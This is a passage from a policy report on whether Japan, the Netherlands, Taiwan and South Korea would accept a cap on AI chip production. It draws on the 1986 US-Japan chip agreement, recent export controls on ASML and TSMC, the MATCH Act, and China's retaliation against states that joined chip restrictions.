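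Japan might do better financially to give up Rapidus in return for help for its toolmakers, which earn money today. About 950 people work for Rapidus in Hokkaido, and more than 2,000 construction workers are on the site each day, so ending the project would do much less local harm than a similar loss in South Korea's new chip region. A treaty could also give the government a respectable reason to end a project that may fail anyway. One official told Okasaka and Nussey that nobody would know the result for ten years and "no one will be able to take responsibility". But Takaichi has tied her growth policy to Rapidus, and her government would probably hold out for a quota first.

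The United States might help Japan get a reserve. IBM developed much of Rapidus's technology, and its Japanese subsidiary is a shareholder, according to Design & Reuse. Daishiro Yamagiwa, who leads the ruling party's group on chip strategy, says Rapidus may also manufacture in the United States. Manufacturing there would give American negotiators a reason to support the reserve, though Japan would then have to share some of the jobs.

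Japan also has historical reasons to distrust any arrangement that fixes its share. It had about half of the world chip market in the 1980s and has less than 10% today, and METI's briefing lists trade friction with the United States among the causes. The two countries' 1986 chip agreement held back Japanese firms and left more of the market to newcomers, including South Korean firms, whereas under a cap now Japan would be the newcomer.

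## The 1986 agreement that held back Japanese chip output

Japan has cut chip production under American pressure before. In 1986 it promised that its companies would stop selling memory chips too cheaply, and within months its trade ministry was telling them to make fewer. The two governments never agreed to limit output, and the cuts were only meant to raise prices. The case is therefore better evidence of how an ally behaves under pressure than of how a cap would work.

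### Japan's rise and the American complaints

In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin (1996) reports that the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986. Over the same years the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%. Japanese chipmakers spent about 28% of their sales on new plant and equipment between 1978 and 1985, against 16% for American firms. Most of the Japanese chipmakers were part of large electronics groups with close ties to a bank, so they could keep investing through a slump and had spare capacity when demand returned.

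Irwin thinks the Japanese government helped only modestly. Kenneth Flamm's *Mismanaged Trade* (1996) gives more credit to joint projects between government and industry in the 1970s, according to *Flawed Policy*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology.

Then the computer market slowed. Between early 1984 and mid-1985, the price of a 256K DRAM, the newest type, fell from $31 to $3. Intel, Motorola, AMD and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAM, and Mostek went bankrupt. Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American firms still selling it on the open market. The Japanese firms kept making DRAM, though Tech Monitor reported that they lost $4 billion on memory in 1985–86, twice as much as their American competitors.

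The American firms complained under two laws. One of them, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, allows the US government to retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. In June 1985 the industry's trade association filed a Section 301 petition, arguing that Japan kept foreign chips out of its home market, where the American share had stayed near 10% for a decade. American toolmakers opposed the petition because orders from Japan were keeping them in business. ASML would have a similar reason to oppose a cap now.

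Anti-dumping law puts duties on imports sold below "fair value". Micron filed a case in June, three other firms followed in September, and in December the Commerce Department took the unusual step of opening its own. Dumping traditionally means selling abroad for less than at home, but Flamm notes that an American complaint of 1985 alleged that Japanese firms were selling below their full costs, while acknowledging that prices might be slightly higher in the United States than in Japan.

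Flamm considers this normal in an industry where costs fall with experience. Suppose the first million chips cost $4 each to make and the next three million cost $2. A company that charges $3 throughout loses $1 million on the first batch and makes $3 million on the second. Irwin is also sceptical. He reports that the one Japanese firm with verifiable profit figures had earned more than the 8% that American law required. Irwin worked at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 1986–87, and its economists were among those who doubted the industry's case.

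### What Japan signed

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI, now METI) first offered a minimum price for exports to the United States alone. The Americans refused because computer makers in the United States would have paid more for chips than their foreign rivals, and American chipmakers would still have faced cheap Japanese chips in other markets.

The US Commerce Department had found preliminary dumping margins averaging about 40% on the newest DRAMs from Japan, and the duties would become final unless the two countries settled. The House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 for retaliation if the talks on market access failed. In late June the deputy US trade representative, Michael Smith, told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which Irwin thinks was a bluff. The negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on 30 July 1986.

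Under the agreement, the Commerce Department set a minimum American price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on that company's costs. For other countries, MITI promised only to monitor costs and prices. Washington thought this obliged Japan to stop cheap sales everywhere, but MITI later denied that it did. The closest the agreement came to limiting output was a provision, reproduced in The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024), that the two governments would avoid policies that stimulated "inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity".

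A secret side letter covered Japan's home market, where foreign firms held 8.5%. The Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that this share would rise to slightly above 20% within five years, and said that it "considers that this can be realized". Washington treated this as a promise, but Tokyo disagreed. Because the letter was officially secret, the Americans could not cite it publicly to support their reading.

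### How MITI got companies to produce less

MITI had no legal power to order a production cut, so it relied on forecasts and persuasion. Every quarter it surveyed chipmakers and their main customers, and a committee of producers, users and academics turned the answers into a forecast of supply and demand. MITI published the forecast and asked companies to keep output close to it. It did not set company quotas, and Japanese law forbade the companies to agree on volumes among themselves. These details come from *Japan* (1988), a panel report under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.

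From November 1986, MITI also used export licence applications to check chip prices. Chips already needed licences, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. In January 1987 MITI lowered the value at which a shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen (roughly $6,500) to 50,000 yen (roughly $330). Applications almost doubled, and some exporters waited up to three months. MITI never refused a licence because the price was too low, but an exporter who filed a false price report risked six months in prison.

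Many companies ignored MITI's first requests to cut output. Materials and labour were a small part of a chip's cost, so selling one more chip brought in cash even in a glut. A company that cut back alone would also have lost sales to its rivals. The Japanese industry association felt MITI had abandoned it in the negotiations. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reportedly one of the least cooperative firms, although the agreement was meant to help American chipmakers.

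Brokers also bought cheap chips in Japan and resold them elsewhere in Asia, and there were stories of smugglers driving them into the United States from Canada and Mexico. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 per chip made each full load worth about $50,000.

In February 1987 MITI asked for deeper cuts, which Irwin puts at 10%. According to the GATT report, a paper that Japan presented to Washington that April gave much larger cuts, to 23% below the late-1986 level in the first quarter and 32% below it in the second. Both could be right if the 10% was a further cut to a forecast that was already lower. Japan was also trying to avoid sanctions, so it had a reason to make its efforts look impressive. The figures are what MITI asked for, and companies may have cut less.

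The effort came too late for Washington. On 17 April President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, the first such retaliation against Japan since the war. Of the total, $135 million responded to continued cheap sales in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on foreign firms' share of the Japanese market. The administration chose products made by the main chipmakers, NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Matsushita.

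The companies then followed MITI's guidance more closely. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, because the tariffs had shown companies that they should listen to the ministry. By November Washington was satisfied with prices in other countries and had lifted the $135 million part of the tariffs. The rest stayed until 1991.

### Who gained and who paid

DRAM prices normally fall every year, but the US price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* reports a steeper rise, with chip prices more than doubling in a little over a year, and cites Flamm's estimate that this added over $100 to the price of a $600 computer. Singapore's government told the GATT panel that DRAM prices there rose from $1.80 to $2.70.

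Irwin attributes the price rise to a boom in computer sales and to the production cuts, which had also discouraged investment in new capacity. Flamm puts more weight on collusion, arguing that MITI's guidance created a cartel that the companies then ran privately. Irwin also sees signs of collusion, because DRAM prices stayed well above the official minimum even after MITI began intervening less in 1989.

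EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power, had the same kind of price floor, but their price did not jump. American firms had never left that market, so Japanese firms had too small a share to push prices up. Likewise, a cap would raise prices only if it covered most of the producers.

Japanese chipmakers made about $1.2 billion on one type of DRAM in 1988. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, calculates that Japanese firms accounted for about 90% of the memory output that benefited from the price floor. He notes that the floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips for less than their foreign competitors.

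Only two American firms gained much from higher DRAM prices. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAM brought in up to 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. None of the firms that had left the market came back. In a rough estimate that Irwin cites, Hufbauer and Elliott found that American buyers lost $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign chipmakers gained $835 million, about 70% of what the buyers lost.

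South Korean firms benefited from the agreement, which did not cover them. Irwin says that higher world prices sped up the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Samsung overtook Toshiba as the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s, and the chip businesses of Goldstar and Hyundai later merged into what is now SK Hynix. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the agreement, since Samsung might well have caught up anyway, only later and with less money.

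Korean firms soon faced the same treatment when Micron filed a dumping case against them in 1992. The Commerce Department's preliminary dumping margin for Samsung was 87.4%. South Korea expected duties to be worse than a restraint much like Japan's, so its industry offered to monitor export prices and its government offered to increase sales of American chips in Korea. Washington turned the offer down because Micron preferred duties. Samsung's final margin was 0.74%.

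American computer makers eventually got the price floors removed. Their industry was larger than the chipmakers', with shipments of about $60 billion in 1989 against $26 billion, but they did not organise until that year. In 1991 a new agreement dropped the floors and put the 20% target in the main text. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese market reached 20.2% at the end of 1992. Irwin and Flamm both reject the explanation that Japanese demand had simply shifted towards products the Americans made better, and Irwin thinks MITI's pressure on buyers probably helped.

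### The European complaint

The European Economic Community took Japan to GATT over the agreement, arguing that Japan was forcing up the price of chips for European manufacturers while their Japanese competitors bought them cheaply at home. GATT's Article XI bans restrictions on exports other than duties, taxes and charges. Japan replied that MITI's requests had no legal force, and that companies had held back in their own interest. It told the panel that Japanese society was "not so feudalistic" that firms would readily obey such requests.

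The panel found that companies had strong enough reasons to comply with the requests and that the system depended on government action. In late 1986, when companies had been freer to choose, they had kept producing more than MITI thought the market needed. Japan's April 1987 paper to Washington had also referred to "recently-ordered production cut-backs", which was hard to reconcile with Japan's claim that the measures were voluntary. The panel concluded in 1988 that the measures worked like a formal system of export control and broke Article XI. It also ruled against the licence delays.

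The ruling was about exports and did not decide whether a government may limit production as such. The panel treated the production forecasts as strengthening the export measures. Japan's ambassador, Yoshio Hatano, disputed this view of the forecasts but said Japan would comply if GATT adopted the report, according to SUNS (1988), a Geneva trade bulletin.

Complying was awkward because Washington still expected Japan to prevent cheap sales abroad. An unnamed MITI official said it was "almost impossible" to find a solution that suited both sides (Los Angeles Times, *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*). In March 1989 Japan said it would collect price information only after chips had been exported (Raghavan (1989), *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). The Community then signed its own agreement with Japan, setting minimum prices for chips sold in Europe. The Community's main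 objection seems to have been that others had been setting the prices.

### How far the comparison holds

In 1986 Japan depended on the United States for its defence and much of its export income, as the chip states do now. But the threats that persuaded Japan to agree were all about trade. The alliance probably protected Japan, since the State Department and the National Security Council had resisted action against it for years. Officials who wanted to force a cap on allies today might meet similar resistance inside their own government, though Washington has pressed allies harder on chips since 2019.

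The tariffs covered well under 1% of Japan's exports to the United States. Such a small penalty could work because Washington threatened more, and because Japanese chipmakers were losing money in a glut and benefited from producing less. Chipmakers are earning record profits in 2026, so the same cut would be much harder for them to accept, and imposing it would take a far larger threat. Washington put tariffs on other products that Toshiba and Hitachi made. It could do the same to Samsung, which sells phones and televisions, but not as easily to TSMC, which makes only chips.

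American chipmakers asked for the 1986 agreement, and its main opponents took more than two years to organise. A cap would face opposition from American business from the start, because it would take chips from Nvidia, Google and the AI companies. But the aim in 1986 was commercial, so there was little reason to keep the price floors once enough American companies were unhappy. A government that believed a cap was preventing a catastrophe would have a much stronger reason to overrule its own companies.

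The cuts of 1987 were also short and did not restrict research. Japanese firms went on to the next generation of DRAM and earned large profits from it. MIRI's limits on research would prevent that, perhaps for decades. Nobody tested whether Japan would have accepted such terms.

Japan seems to have accepted the agreement only reluctantly. When it was about to expire in 1991, the Japanese government at first denied that a new one was necessary, and signed only after the United States agreed to lift the remaining tariffs. The companies, however, seem to have kept restraining output after MITI eased its pressure on them, because doing so was profitable. If a cap raised chipmakers' profits, as it might for a year or two, the companies could become more reliable supporters of it than their governments.

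That support would not last if competitors outside the cap were free to expand, as Samsung was. High prices would help them pay for new fabs, and the restrained firms would lose market share every year. Chinese firms are the obvious competitors to worry about. South Korean negotiators know from Samsung's history how much an outsider can gain, so they would probably refuse any cap that left out Chinese memory makers.

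## How far the United States can press its allies on chips

Since 2022 the United States has again pressed allies to hold back their chip industries, this time by asking them to refuse certain sales to China. The four chip states have done most of what Washington asked, but they gave up Chinese customers while almost everyone else was ordering more. Their compliance therefore may not show that American pressure would be enough to secure a cap.

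### The Dutch case step by step

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It listed 11 kinds of tool for which China had no foreign substitute, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The department had consulted allies but acted without them because Chinese chipmakers were buying tools as fast as they could and American officials wanted to show allies that the United States would bear costs first.

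The danger was that Dutch and Japanese firms would take over the business American toolmakers lost. CSIS thinks China would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools on its own, but might have recovered in a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

Washington also wanted ASML to sell less to China. The Dutch government had refused to license exports of EUV machines there since 2019, but ASML still sold China deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines. These are the previous generation and can make chips down to seven nanometres. Nikon of Japan is the only other maker of immersion machines. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too".

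President Biden raised the chipmaking machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023. Later that month the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the controls. None of the three governments published the terms, and some officials told CSIS that the agreement was better described as an "understanding" than a "deal". CSIS's sources confirmed that it covered advanced lithography machines and stopped Dutch and Japanese firms from supplying substitutes for the American tools.

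*Challenges to Chokepoints*, a post by Dylan, a Harvard scholar who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, is the main public source on the next two years of talks. In June 2023 the Dutch government introduced an export licence requirement for immersion lithography machines that could align one layer of circuits with another to within 1.5 nanometres, which covered ASML's three best immersion models. It then gave ASML licences to keep shipping them until January 2024.

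Chinese customers used the time to stock up. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, confronted ASML's chief executive, and in January 2024 the Dutch government revoked licences for two of the best DUV models.

By then the United States had extended its own law to less precise Dutch machines. For most sales to China, American export rules cover a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. In October 2023 the Commerce Department cut that threshold to zero for immersion machines with an alignment error of 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to advanced Chinese fabs. The rules then covered, for example, a €50 million machine with €5 million of controlled American parts, which the 25% threshold would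 have exempted.

In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for the same machines, and the American rule stopped applying to them. The Dutch government regained the right to decide on each licence by adopting the American policy.

The foreign direct product rule reaches further, because it can cover a product with no American parts. The Commerce Department used it in December 2024 to control chipmaking tools from other countries. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had matching controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

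Japan had acted with less public argument. In July 2023 it began requiring licences to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, except to 42 friendly countries and territories. The rule did not name China.

### Why Washington held back

Dylan interviewed former senior US and Dutch officials and concluded that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure. One former US official said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". By the definition used here, the Dutch acquiesced more than they consented. The rush of shipments in late 2023 shows how an unwilling partner can keep to an agreement while minimizing its losses.

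In the interviews, former US officials also explained why Washington had not used the foreign direct product rule earlier. The main reason was Biden's commitment to alliances. Some feared that allies would design American parts out of their products, but none mentioned the risk that the Dutch would retaliate. One called the rule a "pistol on the table", and several wished they had pushed harder.

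Dylan thinks the Dutch could not credibly threaten to hold back EUV machines, although nobody else makes them. ASML builds them under an American licence, gets their light source from its subsidiary in San Diego, and depends on chips designed with American software. A Dutch embargo would hurt the United States badly, but it could destroy ASML. Washington could also respond through finance or security.

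This leads Dylan to three conditions for real leverage. A middle power must control something that the leading powers cannot easily replace. Losing access to it must harm the leading power more than it harms the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand escalation long enough to matter. The Netherlands met only the first condition.

There is some evidence that the Dutch had influence. The October 2022 controls hurt American toolmakers first, especially Lam Research, and a senior Commerce Department official called them a "down payment" to allies. The Dutch also got a delay of several months. Dylan replies that Washington would not have imposed the controls unless it had expected them to slow China, and that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch government in one way, by letting it tell Beijing that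 Washington had forced it to act.

The post is a preview of a forthcoming paper, based on a few weeks of research and anonymous interviews. The interviewees spoke after ASML's Chinese sales had soared, which may explain why so many thought they had been too gentle. The Dutch never threatened to retaliate. The interviews therefore show that American officials did not expect retaliation over one part of ASML's business, but a demand that threatened most of it could make a Dutch government take more risks.

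### A deadline for allies

Some senators from both parties want to replace negotiation with a deadline. In April 2026 they introduced the MATCH Act to keep adversaries from buying "chokepoint" tools that they cannot build themselves (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). The bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

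If an ally missed the bill's deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself and widen the foreign direct product rule, according to Manufacturing Dive. MeriTalk lists five Chinese chipmakers that would face tighter restrictions, including Huawei, SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. In 2023 American officials could hold the rule in reserve as a threat, but the bill would leave them much less choice about using it.

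The Dutch have publicly opposed the bill for months. Sjoerdsma's trip to Washington in June was the cabinet's second in a short time, and he left the talks irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

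On 2 December, Dutch Prime Minister Jetten called the MATCH Act "extraordinarily unwise" beside President Macron in Paris and said existing agreements were enough (Dagblad010, *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they were meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Days later, Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

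These efforts will probably fail. In July lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Dagblad010 expects a vote in mid-December and sees almost no chance of defeat while the MATCH Act stays attached to the defence budget. If the president signed the bill on 31 December and the allies' deadline were counted from that day, it would fall on 30 May 2027.

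Sjoerdsma says the cabinet is preparing for the bill to pass. So far the Dutch have relied on speeches, letters and European support, and they do not seem to have threatened to withhold machines from American customers, which fits Dylan's account. The Dutch also objected in 2022 and then complied.

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that this kind of pressure can also make the next request harder. The Netherlands and Japan would need their legislatures to approve some of the changes, and Trump's remarks about Japan and his threats against a NATO ally have made voters in both countries less open to closer cooperation. The Commerce Department has also lost many of the experts who negotiated the earlier controls, and an output cap would need far more detailed talks than a list of machines did.

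### Taiwan and its largest company

Taiwan has needed less pressing than the Netherlands. CSIS reported that soon after the October 2022 rules, Taiwan publicly said it would support enforcement of the foreign direct product rule. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of buyers that exporters need a licence to supply. It has also planned controls on AI chip sales to all of China, not just to named companies.

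Taiwan probably adopted these measures more willingly than the Dutch adopted theirs, because it has its own reasons to keep powerful chips from China, which threatens to invade it. The measures are weak evidence about whether Taipei would accept an American demand that weakened its position against China, and many Taiwanese would think a cap did that.

Washington can also press TSMC without waiting for Taiwan's government. In 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, which had accounted for about 14% of TSMC's 2019 sales. TSMC's sales rose by about a quarter in dollars in 2021, its first full year without Huawei.

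The latest example is a set of Commerce Department rules that took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, TSMC could check the computing power of certain Chinese chip designs and make those that fell below the American limits. The rules ended that option for affected customers, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC told its staff to halt affected orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence. Chinese designers can generally still order chips on the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, provided the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging.

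TSMC must look more closely at each customer's parent company, shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in other countries. The American list of approved chip designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no mainland Chinese company. Samsung suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

The United States thus changed within days what TSMC would make, before Taiwan had passed any new law. The same records of customers, packaging plants and shipments would help inspectors track chips under a cap. They would be evidence that a company can obey Washington, but not that its government had consented to a cap. If an American court struck down the rules or a later president withdrew them, Taiwan would have no limit of its own on TSMC.

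### Tariffs, investment and Pax Silica

Washington has also used tariffs to win investment promises from three of the four. In July 2025 Japan promised $550 billion of investment in the United States, and most of its goods got a 15% tariff instead of the threatened 25%. South Korea promised $350 billion for the same rate. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed to $250 billion of investment by its companies, plus $250 billion in credit guarantees, and its tariff also fell to 15%. The promised investment equals about 13% of a year's GDP for Japan, 19% for South Korea and more than a quarter for Taiwan.

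Those figures make the threats look stronger than they were. Much of the Japanese money would be loans and guarantees, and South Korea will pay its share over many years. Companies such as TSMC were already planning to build in America because their customers are there. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind these deals. Chip tariffs, the threat that matters most here, rest on a separate national-security law, so Washington can still threaten to use them.

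Taiwan's deal also rewards chipmakers for expanding. A company building a plant in the United States may import up to two and a half times its planned capacity free of chip tariffs during construction. For example, the owner of a plant planned to process 100,000 wafers a year could import the chips from 250,000 wafers. A president who wanted a cap would have to replace these terms, because they let a company import more chips tariff-free if it plans a bigger American plant.

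Besides tariffs, some allies fear that refusing American export controls could lead Washington to withhold weapons or intelligence, according to CSIS. South Korean firms are also vulnerable because their factories in China need American permission to receive new tools. A president could use all of these threats to demand a cap, but would risk the military ties that the United States also relies on.

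Pax Silica relies more on incentives than threats, offering members a closer role in American plans for supplying AI hardware. The Netherlands joined in the same month that Sjoerdsma was in Washington fighting the MATCH Act, so a government can join American chip policy while resisting a costly part of it. All four states already take part in some form, which would give Washington a convenient place to propose a cap. But a cap on output would work against their reason for joining.

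### Closing one market and limiting all of them

ASML's accounts show that the controls have cost it little so far. The table gives approximate amounts, combining ASML's total sales with the share of sales from China that Dylan, CSIS and Quell give for 2022, 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Total sales | Share from China | Sales in China | Sales elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €21 billion | 14% | €3 billion | €18 billion |
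| 2025 | €33 billion | 27% | €9 billion | €24 billion |
| 2026 (expected) | €44–45 billion | about 20% | €9 billion | €36 billion |

ASML, the largest Dutch company, would have sold more to China without the controls, particularly if it could have sold EUV machines there. Even so, its Chinese sales are about three times what they were in 2022, its sales elsewhere have doubled, and it has had the best years in its history.

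The MATCH Act would take away much more. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. A freeze on AI chip capacity could cost ASML €14–28 billion a year by the earlier estimate, with no growing market elsewhere to make up for it. The smaller loss has already brought the prime minister into the dispute, so a demand for a freeze would surely meet stronger resistance.

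Chipmakers would notice the same difference. Suppose TSMC can make 100 units of AI chips, 8 of them for Chinese designers, while other customers are waiting for 20 more. If Washington bans the Chinese orders, other customers buy those 8 units and TSMC still sells 100. If a treaty caps output at 70, TSMC sells 70, however many customers are waiting. The November rules may therefore have cost TSMC almost nothing, and its quick compliance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a cap.

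The controls also targeted China, which some of the allies already distrusted. Japan and Taiwan worry about Chinese military power, and Dutch attitudes to China hardened during the negotiations. An output cap would limit sales to friendly countries, above all the United States. To agree to it, governments would have to believe that AI itself was dangerous, because the cap's supporters could not argue that the lost chips would otherwise have gone to a rival's army.

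One Dutch objection to the MATCH Act would also apply to a cap that left out China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that restricting sales will push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. A cap that covered China's fabs and toolmakers would address this concern.

If Washington wanted a cap, it would have strong means of enforcing one. It could use the foreign direct product rule to require a licence for every advanced AI chip, whoever the buyer, and stop granting licences once it had approved a set number of chips. The Commerce Department's withdrawn draft of March 2026 would have created part of that system. TSMC and SK Hynix also use American tools, which need American parts and engineers. Japan and the Netherlands could hardly make up for losing the American market by selling elsewhere.

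A state resisting a cap would find Dylan's three conditions no easier to meet. TSMC is as hard to replace as ASML, but Taiwan depends on American arms and could not withstand a long dispute. South Korea hosts American troops, and its memory chipmakers have a close American competitor in Micron. If the four refused together, they could do the United States much more damage than the Dutch could alone. Nobody has tested that, because the governments that reached arrangements with Washington in 2023 negotiated in parallel, not as a group.

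Computer simulations do not fill the gap. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) has language models play the governments and companies that a policy affects, each with a persona drawn from public records. Its running example is the October 2022 controls, which affected foundries, allied toolmakers and governments that the rules never name.

An agent that starts from a government's past record may just repeat it, and it has nothing to lose from its answer. The benchmark scores whether a measure passes, whom it affects and whether it helps or harms them, but not whether the agents take the right actions. The models may also have learned during training what happened after 2022. The exercise can suggest arguments that negotiators might use, but it is poor evidence of how allies would answer a demand for a cap.

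A cap would also need the support of the United States, which now opposes one. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and the bills in Congress are meant to keep chips and tools from China while American companies buy as many chips as they can. Washington could use the same instruments against a cap. If the four states announced a joint limit next month, for example, it could threaten them with tariffs until they dropped it.

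If a later president changed course after an AI disaster, allies would first look at what the United States gave up. In 2022 American toolmakers lost Chinese sales before the Dutch did, and former officials thought this had helped persuade the Dutch government. The equivalent for a cap would be limits on Intel, TSMC's Arizona plants and Nvidia's orders. A president who spared all three would be asking Taiwan and South Korea to shrink their chip industries while America's grew.

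The Dutch and Japanese would probably then restrict their tools within about a year, much as they did in 2023, because they have less to lose than Taiwan or South Korea and already have licensing systems. Their governments would also wonder how long the policy would last. Washington dropped its March licensing draft within days, and it now allows H200 sales to China, which it used to ban. An ally that expected another reversal could accept the cap, keep its engineers and tools ready, and wait for the next election.

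## How China has punished states that joined chip restrictions

China has so far reacted fairly mildly to chip controls. It has been much harsher in disputes over Taiwan, a missile battery and the ownership of one Dutch company. Those disputes are a better guide to what it might do to a government that signed a cap it disliked.

### Mineral licences after the 2023 controls

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its licence rule for ASML's machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. China makes nearly all the world's raw gallium, used in radar and power chips, and more than half of its germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, but shipments resumed in September.

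China's 2023 licensing requirement for gallium and germanium exports applied to every foreign buyer, so Beijing did not have to name the countries it was punishing. Japan and the Netherlands were among the largest importers of Chinese gallium, but an AI processor needs very little of either metal, and neither government dropped its controls on chipmaking equipment. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe retaliation if it restricted toolmakers further, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan tightened its controls a few months later anyway.

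In October 2025 China announced a much stronger measure, which would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. A €200 million lithography machine would have needed a licence if it contained €200,000 of Chinese magnets. Licence applications for chips of 14 nanometres and below, and for the machines that make them, would have been reviewed case by case. The measure was China's version of the US foreign direct product rule and could have applied to both ASML and TSMC.

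China suspended the rule after Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month. In return, Washington postponed a rule extending its blacklists to companies owned by blacklisted firms. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind this truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and China keeps critical minerals flowing. The two leaders agreed to maintain the truce at their November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). China has therefore used its most powerful measure against chipmakers mainly to bargain with the United States, and the four states had little say in when China imposed or suspended it.

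### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes some of the world's cheapest chips, for cars and household goods. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used an emergency statute to take control of Nexperia's main decisions because he feared that Wingtech was moving its technology and production to China. CSIS thinks American pressure over the blacklist rule was part of the reason.

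On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its chips in China, so carmakers around the world began running short of parts that cost a few cents. Honda had to shut down production in Mexico. After the Busan meeting China began exempting civilian orders, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill.

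The minister could back down, but he could not lift the measures that an Amsterdam court had separately imposed. The court had suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and taken control of Wingtech's Nexperia shares away from Wingtech, and it kept both measures in place. Nexperia has been splitting in two ever since. In September 2026 a Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, a Dutch equipment maker, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Nexperia is now suing Wingtech and others for about $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

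On 11 November the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refused. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). The officials the court appointed to run Nexperia are looking for investors to buy a stake, possibly a majority one (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

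China was defending a Chinese-owned company here, so the case is only a rough guide to how it would respond to a cap. But it shows how quickly a small dependence can become a crisis. ASML does not send its machines to China for finishing, so Beijing could not stop its deliveries in the same way. It could, however, cut off rare earths and parts to ASML's suppliers, and it could target the Netherlands alone, because EU member states still run their own export controls. CSIS warns that this leaves the Dutch more exposed to reprisals than a common European policy would.

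### Japan since November 2025

On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, the legal condition for using its armed forces to defend another country. China demanded that she take it back, and she refused.

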